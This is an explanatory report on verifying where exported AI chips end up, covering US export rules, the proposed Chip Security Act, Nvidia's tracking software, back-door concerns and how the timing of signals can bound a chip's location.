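# Tracking AI chips and models after export, and checking claims that they have no back door

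## How AI chips reach buyers abroad, and what has to be verified

AI chips are processors built to do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of the advanced ones are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first used for video games, and the best known are made by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted where these chips may go, mainly to keep them from strengthening China's military and intelligence services. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules.

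Some chips reach China anyway. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, maintained for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Congress was by then considering the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would require exported chips to include a way to confirm their location.

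That remedy creates a second problem, because a chip that can report on itself might also contain undisclosed functions. Chinese authorities have asked Nvidia about this, and Nvidia has replied that its chips contain none. The US government wants to know where the chips are and foreign buyers want to know what is inside them, so both need checks that an outsider can carry out.

### From a Taiwanese factory to a foreign data center

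Nvidia designs an AI chip in California and pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make it. By the time the chip leaves production, it has a serial number and a unique secret cryptographic key built into its circuits. Few companies have handled it by then, and they know each other well.

Nvidia sells the chip to a server builder, which mounts it in a server with other chips and parts from other suppliers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE among these builders. The finished server can weigh several thousand pounds and be as large as a refrigerator, according to GZERO Media. It then moves through customs under its own label, so anyone who wants to know which chips are inside has to open it, query it or rely on the paperwork.

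Some customers buy straight from Nvidia or from the builder. For the rest, the builder sells to a distributor, which supplies resellers and rarely deals with end customers. Avellar and Grunewald count only a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, whereas the resellers are numerous small firms scattered across the world. The reseller sells to a data center operator, which may rent out the machine's computing power. Huang placed the leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Taken literally, that means the reseller, because the builder is Nvidia's customer and the distributor is the builder's.

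Each sale produces documents: a purchase order, an invoice, a statement of who will use the goods and for what, a bill of lading or air waybill from the carrier, and a receiving report at the warehouse. An auditor can compare these to see whether the quantities and names agree. But the parties to the sale write most of the documents, and a buyer can forge them or hide behind a shell company. For that reason, Avellar and Grunewald rate documentation checks as low in effectiveness, useful on their own mainly against people of low to moderate sophistication. Grunewald described the usual method to Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Because the first import is legal, its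 documents may be genuine.

Responsibility also weakens along the supply chain. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. The term is broader than it sounds, because a seller who sees warning signs in a transaction must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. US law still applies to the chips after export and so binds foreign resellers, but US officials generally need a foreign government's help to examine the resellers' books. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) points out that US rules already require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but that enforcement is lacking, particularly against intermediaries.

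Other governments can add their own records. In July 2025, for example, Malaysia began requiring permits to move high-performance US chips, including those only passing through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*.

The last gap in tracking comes after delivery. License applications and export filings give BIS a running total of what a company has received, but not an inventory of what it still has, and the general recordkeeping rules do not require a data center to keep one. BIS had required inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centers it had approved in advance under its Validated End User program. The agency's rule of November 2026 abolished that authorization, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

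### Which chips the United States restricts, and to whom

The controls began in October 2022 with a rule against selling advanced chips to China. Chip designers responded with products that fell just below the performance limits, so in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the test to catch them. It also extended the license requirement to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, and to companies with headquarters in China wherever they operate. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which required a license for exports worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Policy toward China then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not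 the company's best. Since January 2026 BIS has decided applications for chips up to roughly that level case by case, where it previously presumed a refusal, according to JD Supra. The administration approved nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally rescinds the worldwide rule and requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. It also covers data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

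*Diversion* means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow, so what counts as diversion changes with the export rules. An H200 that arrives in Beijing under a license is not diverted. A Singaporean cloud company could also buy a chip in 2025, when it needed no license, and rent it to a Chinese customer from its own building without diverting it. If the company had shipped that chip to Shanghai without a license, that would have been diversion. Counting the Nvidia chips that Chinese customers use therefore does not give the number of diverted chips, and a method that detects Chinese use may miss diversion, or vice versa.

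### Location, user and use

Tracking a chip can mean finding out where it is, who controls it, or what it is used for. Avellar and Grunewald group their verification methods in a similar way, and the November 2026 rule shows why answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

The license requirement for Malaysia or Thailand concerns where the chips are, a physical fact that inspections or instruments can help establish.

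Who controls a chip depends on law and ownership. A subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a license for its chips even if its data center is in a country the rules don't otherwise restrict, and measuring a chip's location won't reveal the parent company. Sellers usually rely on a know-your-customer check, which looks into who the buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Because this check is done before the sale, it cannot reveal that the chips changed hands a year later.

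Use is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because the same servers can do permitted work in the morning and restricted work in the afternoon. Under the new rule, a data center that supplies large amounts of computing to a Chinese company needs a license, unless the work is a commercial recommender system, the software an online shop or social network uses to choose what to show its visitors. The need for a license can therefore depend on the workload, even when the customer and the machines stay the same. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips a company lawfully installed abroad can come to need a new authorization if the use of their computing power changes. Even a perfect location check would not detect such a change, because the chips have not moved.

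The questions remain even when a chip is in China with permission. Under one condition of the January 2026 policy published in the Federal Register, the Chinese recipient must screen its users to keep unauthorized parties from accessing the chips remotely.

An AI model raises a fourth question, which is how many copies exist. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training and stored as files. A chip can be in only one place, so proof that it is in Kuala Lumpur is also proof that it is not in Shenzhen. But someone can copy a model's files without changing the original, so an inspector who finds the model on the authorized server has learned nothing about other servers. The 2025 worldwide rule contained an export control on the weights of certain advanced models that their developers had not published. BIS never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule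 removed it.

### How a chip identifies itself

Any check on a particular chip must first confirm the chip's identity. Serial numbers are a poor basis for this, because a smuggler can move a label from one device to another. Modern AI chips offer a better one called *attestation*, a proof of the chip's identity and state signed with a secret key held inside the chip.

1. During production the chip acquires its own secret key. The maker keeps a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them.
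2. Whoever wants to verify the chip sends it a challenge, a long random number never used before.
3. The chip combines the challenge with a short fingerprint of the firmware it is running (firmware being the low-level software that operates a device), signs the combination with its secret key, and sends it back.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key, and confirms that the reply contains the challenge it has just sent.

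If the signature is valid, something holding that chip's key produced the reply after the challenge was sent. The reply can't be a recording, because nobody could have prepared an answer to the random number before it was generated. This assumes that no one has extracted the key from the chip and that the maker has published an honest list of public keys. A buyer who distrusts the maker may not accept the second assumption.

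The chip's signature would be equally valid from Singapore or Shanghai, so it doesn't show where the chip is. A computer in Singapore could also accept the challenge, forward it to the chip in Shanghai and pass the answer back. Verifying location therefore requires another measurement, and the leading proposal is for a trusted computer at a known place to time the chip's reply.

Attestation also needs a chip with power and a network connection. A chip in a shipping crate cannot respond, and Avellar and Grunewald accept that the method would miss a diversion in transit at the time it happens. This gap matters because Transformer reported that smuggling typically occurs in transit, on established trade routes. A verifier would eventually notice that a chip had not started responding when it should have, but a chip that is broken or in storage would also fail to respond.

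### Back doors, kill switches and functions the owner dislikes

A *back door* is a hidden way to gain access to a system or change its behavior without the owner's consent. A *kill switch* is a function that lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. A device can have one without the other, though public debate tends to confuse them. For example, a secret channel that only copies out data is a back door but not a kill switch. If the maker describes a remote shutdown in the manual, the chip has a kill switch, but the shutdown isn't a back door because it isn't hidden.

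Location checks based on timing don't need a kill switch or a back door, as Transformer noted when Nvidia publicly denied in 2025 that its chips contained either. A timing check gets a signed reply from the chip and doesn't affect its operation. The owner may still object, because many companies would rather not have a foreign government, or a supplier answerable to one, know where their equipment is.

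That objection concerns a *documented* function, and disputes about hidden functions are different. The owner of a chip with documented location reporting can read the terms, bargain over them, block the traffic or buy from someone else. An owner who does not know about a function can do none of these things, and any dispute is over whether the function exists. The distinction is less clear in practice, because makers can usually update firmware after sale, and a fully documented update channel can later deliver undocumented code. It may also matter little commercially. According to Transformer, Nvidia treats worries about back doors and worries about tracking as a single problem, a loss of trust among customers overseas.

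### What "airtight" would mean

Politicians set a high bar for tracking. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China that the door "must be slammed shut" and locked. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked Huang over past claims that Nvidia tracked every chip, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Testing such language requires a definition, and a tracking system can reasonably be called *airtight* if it detects every diversion. One missed diversion is enough to refute a claim that a system is airtight, but confirming the claim is much harder because the system's own records cannot include the diversions it missed. Those come to light, if at all, through a prosecution or a chip that turns up for sale.

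Avellar and Grunewald deliberately set a lower standard. They expect that any single tool can be evaded, and they count a mechanism as worthwhile if it makes evasion more costly. As an invented example, suppose that each exported chip has an independent 1 percent chance of being called in for a check during the year, and that a check on a diverted chip always exposes it. A smuggler who diverts *n* chips escapes with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for 10 chips and under 1 percent for 500. The system would miss most small diversions but catch almost anyone who tried to fill a data center. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm small quantities do, and on whether smugglers can split a large order among many shell companies so that no single discovery leads to the rest.

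Tracking at either standard has one advantage over the search for back doors, which is that a chip responding from the right place confirms its location at that moment. Finding a single back door would disprove a claim that there are none, but an inspection that finds nothing can't rule out what the inspectors did not think to look for, and a function designed to stay hidden would be among the hardest to find.

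## What US law, export rules and Nvidia require of exported chips

The Chip Security Act would make some check on a chip's location a condition of exporting it. As of 4 December 2026, it was not yet law, and the existing obligations came from BIS's licensing rules and Nvidia's terms for its customers.

### The Act's status on 4 December 2026

Lawmakers attached the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defense policy. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The same package includes two related measures, the AI Overwatch Act, which would block for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and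 the Match Act, which would tighten controls on the machines that make chips.

The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Senator Tim Scott approved the three bills on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang, and that his was the last approval they needed. The bills have therefore come through the negotiations between House and Senate, when the White House usually presses for changes. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House got another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defense package. Congress still has to pass this year's package, which it has done every year for half a century.

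Until Congress releases the final text, a clause-by-clause reading has to rely on the version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered on 28 June as an addition to the House's defense bill. Eastland's unnamed sources said that the bills had undergone minimal changes, but even a minimal change could matter, because several of the Act's powers depend on whether the text uses "shall" or "may".

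### What the Commerce Department would have to do

The Act gives its instructions to the Secretary of Commerce. All the deadlines are counted from the day of enactment, so the dates below assume, for illustration, that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

| Deadline | Illustrative date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Day of enactment | 31 December 2026 | Commerce begins assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
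| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Commerce publishes a proposed rule |
| One year | 31 December 2027 | Commerce issues the final rule and imposes the requirement |
| Two years | 31 December 2028 | Commerce completes a first review of stronger mechanisms, then repeats it yearly for three years |

Chip companies have a reason to cooperate with the 210-day report because Commerce can use it to recommend looser export rules for chips that have a mechanism.

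The Act's central duty is to require each covered chip to be "secured by a chip security mechanism that enables reliable verification" of whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. The Act does not define "reliable verification", and the rest of the quoted sentence narrows the duty in several ways.

Covered chips are those for AI data centers, so the requirement leaves out ordinary central processors, network switches and chips for other markets. A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. Moving a chip from Malaysia to Thailand without the required license would be diversion, but the mechanism would have to detect it only if Commerce had named Thailand.

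The duty also applies only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in Commerce's report. An earlier version, passed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, instead had "to the maximum extent practicable", as quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The change gives Commerce more control over how far the duty goes. If its report recommends nothing beyond audits, the duty need not go further.

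Another phrase limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Better techniques can be added only through the later reviews, and Commerce may take up to two years after a review to require them. On the illustrative dates, a technique that matured in 2027 might not become mandatory until the end of 2030, if at all.

The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. On a plain reading, it does not cover a chip that is already in a foreign data center and stays there with the same owner.

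The Act also covers remote use less fully than movement. In its initial assessment, Commerce must look for ways to verify whether someone has illegally diverted *or accessed* a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion.

### Reporting, the registry and the waiver

Under the June text, the final rule "may include", but does not have to include, a duty for companies to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. If Commerce creates this duty, it must give companies reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The duty would also cover evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or fool the mechanism.

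Commerce would also gain the power to verify the ownership and location of exported chips and to keep a record of where each one is and who currently uses it. It could require information for that record from anyone who designs, makes, sells, guards, distributes or exports the chips. A complete record would give BIS the inventory of delivered chips it now lacks. It could include chips already abroad, because the power extends to any chip that "has been exported". But Commerce could choose not to create the record, and its accuracy would depend on the information companies supplied.

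Under Huizenga's text, violating the Act or its regulations would violate the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most US export controls on commercial goods, so existing penalties would apply.

Commerce may waive any of the requirements after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It must find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers have not dealt with foreign rivals selling enough chips without such mechanisms. All three findings are required, so a complaint from Nvidia about lost sales would not be enough. Congress must receive a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days before a waiver.

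### What counts as a chip security mechanism

Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, described the goal as having every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to," in Eastland's report. The Act's definition is much broader than a tag. A chip security mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition lists four kinds:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the user's approved location;
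- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
- "ping-based" location verification, in which a trusted landmark server (a computer at a known place) exchanges messages with the chip;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

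The last two items in the list are joined by "or", so one kind of mechanism is enough. Commerce could comply with the Act by sending auditors to count servers, without requiring any new software on a chip. It may also vary the mechanism by region and company. For instance, it could require signal timing from a small cloud company in Malaysia but only a yearly statement from a large American one in Ireland.

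In the Act, an "attestation" is a company's statement about its own inventory, whereas engineers use the word for a signed reply from a chip. Commerce can accept a company's attestation only if the company verifiably certifies that it keeps continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. That condition would suit an American cloud company that owns and runs its foreign data centers, but a reseller would struggle to meet it because it gives up control when it delivers the chips. The condition mentions only US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear how it would apply to a foreign entity that Commerce considers reliable.

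### Kill switches, geofencing and hardware changes

The Act's operative part ends with *rules of construction*, which are instructions on how to read the rest. Under one rule, nothing in the Act may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works. Its examples are a kill switch and *geofencing*, which makes a device stop or slow down outside a permitted area. The same rule covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. A separate rule covers location mechanisms that require physical changes to hardware.

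Other rules exempt chips inside the United States and companies that only manufacture another firm's designs from the requirement. TSMC would therefore have no duty under the Act for the chips it makes for Nvidia, but Nvidia, as the designer, could have one.

These provisions establish that Congress has not ordered a kill switch, but they don't forbid Commerce to require one. Another rule of construction preserves all of Commerce's existing enforcement powers, so whether it could require a kill switch would depend on the laws that grant those powers. The provisions also don't restrict what a chip company builds voluntarily. A foreign buyer worried about remote shutdown would get some reassurance about the Act's purpose, but no guarantee that the chip can't be shut down remotely.

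The Act addresses security more directly in its later reviews. When Commerce considers stronger mechanisms, it must examine whether they could introduce new vulnerabilities and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. It must also give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. The first set of mechanisms, due within a year, is subject only to the general requirement to consult experts and follow good security practice.

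### The January 2026 conditions on H200 sales to China

BIS already attaches conditions to exports of some advanced chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP measures arithmetic speed, taking account of the precision of the numbers. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

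Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay any US customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for US users. Exports of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed half the number the exporter has shipped to US customers since the model's launch.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. It must describe the buyer's physical security and know-your-customer procedures, and list any intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the weights of models trained on the chips will not go to undisclosed users without BIS's authorization. BIS does not specify how an American exporter should verify this inside a Chinese data center.

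The most concrete check takes place before the chips leave the United States. An American laboratory with no stake in the sale must review every shipment, though it may test a sample instead of every chip. It confirms that processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of connections to other chips are no higher than the application states. The review guards against chips that are faster than their license allows, but it does not search for hidden functions, which a Chinese buyer might want checked.

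The testing rule also means that chips from a Taiwanese factory have to enter the United States before they can go to China. BIS still refuses shipments from anywhere else by default. At the same time, the United States raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

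None of the listed conditions requires a location check after delivery. BIS reserves the right to confirm the exporter's certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include a visit, but the exporter does not have to show a year later that the chips are still in the same building. Eastland reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so the conditions currently apply to few sales.

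### The November 2026 license requirement for five countries

BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to its license requirement in November 2026 because of the risk of diversion there. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so a sale of advanced chips from one Malaysian company to another now needs US permission. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other senior officials.

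The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications for the five countries case by case. It will consider each country's own export controls and its cooperation with BIS, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This gives governments a reason to help American investigators. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system.

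When the recipient is exempt because it has a US headquarters or parent, the exporter must instead file monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Katten says these are due on the first business day of the month after each transaction. An American cloud company in Johor can therefore receive chips without a license even when a Malaysian competitor there cannot. The Chip Security Act similarly lets American companies vouch for their own inventories. Both provisions are based on the assumption that a US headquarters lowers the risk of diversion, which is plausible for a company that runs its own data centers and has much to lose from a US prosecution.

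A monthly report records a transaction, so it helps BIS count the chips that went in but does not show that they stayed. The two law firms describe licenses, reports and customer checks in the rule, but no duty to verify a chip's location after delivery. The rule's separate controls on remote computing also rely mainly on customer checks. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so it could still change the details.

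### Nvidia's measures of 30 November 2026

Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The announcement came on 30 November, three days before Huang's public hearing. The software monitors Nvidia's data-center chips, including their identity and location. An industry group that included Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

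The requirement extends an earlier one. Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies in Southeast Asia that they had to enroll to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. For other companies, enrollment was voluntary.

As announced, the new obligation covers only foreign neoclouds. It excludes universities, manufacturers and telephone companies that buy servers for their own use, as well as American cloud companies, even where they operate abroad. Nvidia may also have difficulty reaching all the neoclouds, because one that buys through a reseller may have no contract with Nvidia that could include the requirement. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*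 (2026) observes that this figure indicates how widely customers use the software but does not measure how well it works against diversion.

News reports differ on who would provide the chips' location to the US government. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia would verify the chips' identity and location during BIS inspections. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the neoclouds would provide location information for US government audits. A neocloud that supplies the evidence about itself has more opportunity to falsify it. Neither article describes a continuous feed of this information to the government.

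Nvidia also said it would inspect customers' sites after delivery and appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to Huang. TechRadar found no stated penalty for customers who fail to comply and no enforcement procedure, and TecnoAndroid found no start date for the requirement. Nvidia could refuse to supply a customer who would not install the software. But breaking a supplier's terms is not in itself an export violation, so until Commerce adopts a similar rule, any penalty is up to Nvidia, which has a financial interest in keeping the customer.

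### What the texts leave undecided

*Accuracy.* The terms "reliable verification" and "significant confidence" are not defined numerically. A check can miss a diverted chip or raise a false alarm about a chip that never moved, and making it more sensitive usually causes more false alarms. If, hypothetically, Commerce required monthly checks on a million chips and the checks wrongly failed one compliant chip in a thousand, companies would have about 1,000 false alarms to explain every month, and a small number of diverted chips could go unnoticed among them. The final rule would have to set an acceptable rate for each kind of error and specify whether a check must show that a chip is in the right building or only that it is not in China, which is often much easier.

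The Act requires "periodic" audits and company statements but sets no interval, and it doesn't even use the word "periodic" for the timing of signals. If audits were yearly, a smuggler who removed chips the day after one would have almost twelve months before the next count. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, adds that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, and that a company with advance notice can move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrive. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but Commerce can still require surprise visits in its rule.

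Commerce may keep the registry, but the Act does not settle who would operate the landmark servers or keep their records. It could be Nvidia, BIS or a third party. In the proposed rule, Commerce must seek comments on how companies should share information securely, and must explain how the requirements would work in countries with data localization or privacy laws. It is also unclear who holds the data in Nvidia's program. TecnoAndroid describes a cloud service run by Nvidia that receives the monitoring data, but Tom's Hardware reported, before the new mandate, that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

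A chip that stops replying may have been diverted to China, put in storage or thrown away. Under the Act, reportable events include a mechanism's failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, which is broad enough to cover a missing reply. But the reporting duty is optional, and the Act does not specify what BIS must do with a report or whether the owner may keep buying chips in the meantime. BIS already treats silence more strictly elsewhere. Under the November rule, as Katten explains, if a data center will not provide information about its checks on customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. Commerce could adopt a similar presumption for chips that stop replying, which would put the burden of finding them on the companies that sold or own them.

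## Theory: what the travel time of a signal proves about a chip's location

The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of verification method open. One option is for a landmark server to exchange messages with the chip and time its replies. No message travels faster than light, so a chip that replies very quickly must be close to the landmark. The reply time gives an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark, but not its exact position.

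### From a reply time to a distance

The landmark sends the chip a random challenge, starts a clock, and stops it when the signed reply arrives. This round-trip time, *T*, covers the challenge's journey to the chip, the time the chip spends signing, and the reply's journey back. Let *d* be the straight-line distance between chip and landmark, *v* the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled, and *p* the shortest time in which the chip could have signed. Neither journey can be shorter than *d*, so each takes at least *d*/*v*, and therefore

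*T* ≥ 2*d*/*v* + *p*

Rearranging this gives the limit on distance:

*d* ≤ *v* × (*T* − *p*) / 2

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, the figure used in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Each millisecond of round-trip time, after subtracting the signing time, therefore allows at most 100 km between the chip and the server timing it. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 km.

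The challenge has to be unpredictable, because otherwise a distant chip could sign and send its reply early. Only the landmark's clock matters, so an owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock. An unsigned design outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, notes that halving the round-trip time assumes equal speeds in both directions. Estimating the chip's actual distance requires that assumption, but the upper limit doesn't, since both routes are at least as long as the straight line. The outline also proposes sending about 20 challenges and using the fastest reply, which is sound because every reply gives a valid upper limit and the fastest gives the tightest one.

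### A chip in Johor or in Shenzhen

Suppose a chip's owner claims to keep it in Johor, Malaysia, about 25 km from a landmark in Singapore, but the chip is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from the landmark. A signal from the landmark to Shenzhen and back has to cover 5,200 km, which takes at least 26 ms by fiber and about 17 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The round trip to Johor could take as little as 0.25 ms by fiber. Real networks are slower, but a round-trip travel time of 5 ms would still put the chip within 500 km of Singapore.

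The owner could install a computer in Johor to receive the challenges, but it would not have the chip's key. It would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, which takes at least as long as exchanging messages with Shenzhen directly. Proxies and virtual private networks cannot make the chip appear closer, for the same reason. Timing therefore provides evidence of the chip's location, which attestation does not.

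To rule out all of China, the threshold must be based on the distance from the landmark to the nearest Chinese territory. Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the threshold falls to just under 20 ms by fiber, or about 13 ms at light speed. IAPS's general rule is that a place is covered only if the nearest restricted territory is farther away than the distance limit the measurement gives, and Johor easily meets this condition.

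### What an uncertain signing time costs

The formula subtracts the shortest possible signing time, which may be much less than the actual time. If engineers know only that a chip takes between 1 and 6 ms to sign, the landmark can safely subtract only 1 ms. If the chip takes 6 ms, the other 5 ms count as possible travel time and add 500 km to the limit, or 750 km at light speed. Subtracting the average signing time would be unsafe, because a chip that signed faster than average could be farther away than the calculated limit.

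An extra 500 km makes little difference in Johor, but other places require much more precision. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page for the bill, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles (80 km) but gives no error analysis. A round trip over 80 km of fiber takes 0.8 ms. The travel time over the real distance, plus any delay from unexplained signing time, router queues and bends in the cable, would have to fit within that. This is possible in some places. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports limits from 44 to 298 km, depending on how close the nearest landmarks were.

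Suppose a data center is in northern Vietnam, 60 km from the Chinese border, with a landmark next door. To rule out China, the measurement must place the chip less than 60 km from the landmark, which leaves less than 0.6 ms for all delays at fiber speed, or 0.4 ms at light speed. An accuracy of 50 miles (80 km) would not be enough, and with 5 ms of unexplained signing time, the chip could be hundreds of kilometers inside China. Even in Hanoi, about 135 km from the border, delays could total only about 1.35 ms at fiber speed. The same equipment could therefore easily show that a chip in Johor is outside China but fail to show this for a chip that really is in northern Vietnam.

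### Which speed to assume

The two speeds lead to different kinds of error. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so no smuggler can get around a limit based on that speed. But Internet traffic travels mostly through fiber, on indirect routes, so many chips in their declared locations would reply too slowly to pass. Based on some experiments with real reply times, IAPS suggests that this could happen in more than half of cases.

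In an example from the same work, the assumed signal speed determines whether the timing can exclude China. A chip in Tokyo exchanges messages with a landmark in Osaka, and the average one-way time is 4.665 ms. At fiber speed, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka. That just excludes China, whose nearest corner, by the Russian and North Korean borders, is about 960 km away. At light speed, the limit is 1,400 km, which doesn't exclude China. Even the smaller circle includes part of North Korea. IAPS discounts this because a chip there would be very unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 ms, but that relies on a judgment about North Korea's network, since the distance limit doesn't exclude it. A landmark in Tokyo would avoid both problems.

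Some proposals instead assume that signals travel more slowly than they do in fiber. Landmarks time messages to one another over known distances, and engineers use the results to convert delay into distance under ordinary conditions. The unsigned outline *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests a curve drawn so that about 95 percent of the observations fall within it. This produces smaller circles and fewer false alarms, but the result is only a statistical claim about normal traffic, and a smuggler can pay for a faster connection.

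The usual way to send a signal faster than ordinary internet traffic is to lease *dark fiber*, spare cable that a customer connects for its own use, which avoids congestion and detours. Suppose that ordinary traffic in a region covers 100 km per millisecond. A system calibrated to that speed would place a chip with a 10 ms round trip at most 500 km away, but the chip could be 1,000 km away if the signal used a straight private cable. A limit based on the full speed of light in fiber would allow for that distance. To beat that limit, a smuggler would need radio or laser links, possibly by satellite, and IAPS notes that switching between these and fiber would use up some of the time gained.

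### Why a slow reply proves so little

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one can have causes other than distance. IAPS gives average round-trip times from Seoul of about 356 ms to Shanghai and 349 ms to Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away. Owners can also delay replies on purpose. Timing can therefore "rule out that the chip is further away", as Erich Grunewald told Transformer, but it can't establish that a chip is in China.

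If officials acted only when timing placed a chip in a forbidden country, a smuggler could avoid action by delaying every reply. IAPS therefore proposes a hard time limit for replies, beyond which officials cannot rule out a restricted location. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, similarly suggest that regulators could "assume the worst" when the measurements are inconclusive. A smuggler would then gain nothing by adding delay, but honest owners with poor connections would have to prove where their chips are in some other way, such as an inspection.

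Repeating the test reduces false alarms. A chip that is where its owner says it is needs only one fast reply to pass, and even on a congested network it will probably manage one over several days. Repetition doesn't help a smuggler, as long as the threshold comes from a physical limit. A chip in Shenzhen can't reply to Singapore in 5 ms, however many times it tries.

Methods that try to estimate a chip's actual position are more vulnerable because they treat delay as evidence of distance. An owner can move the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than to others. Gill and colleagues (2010), whose study IAPS describes, shifted estimated positions by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of avoiding detection.

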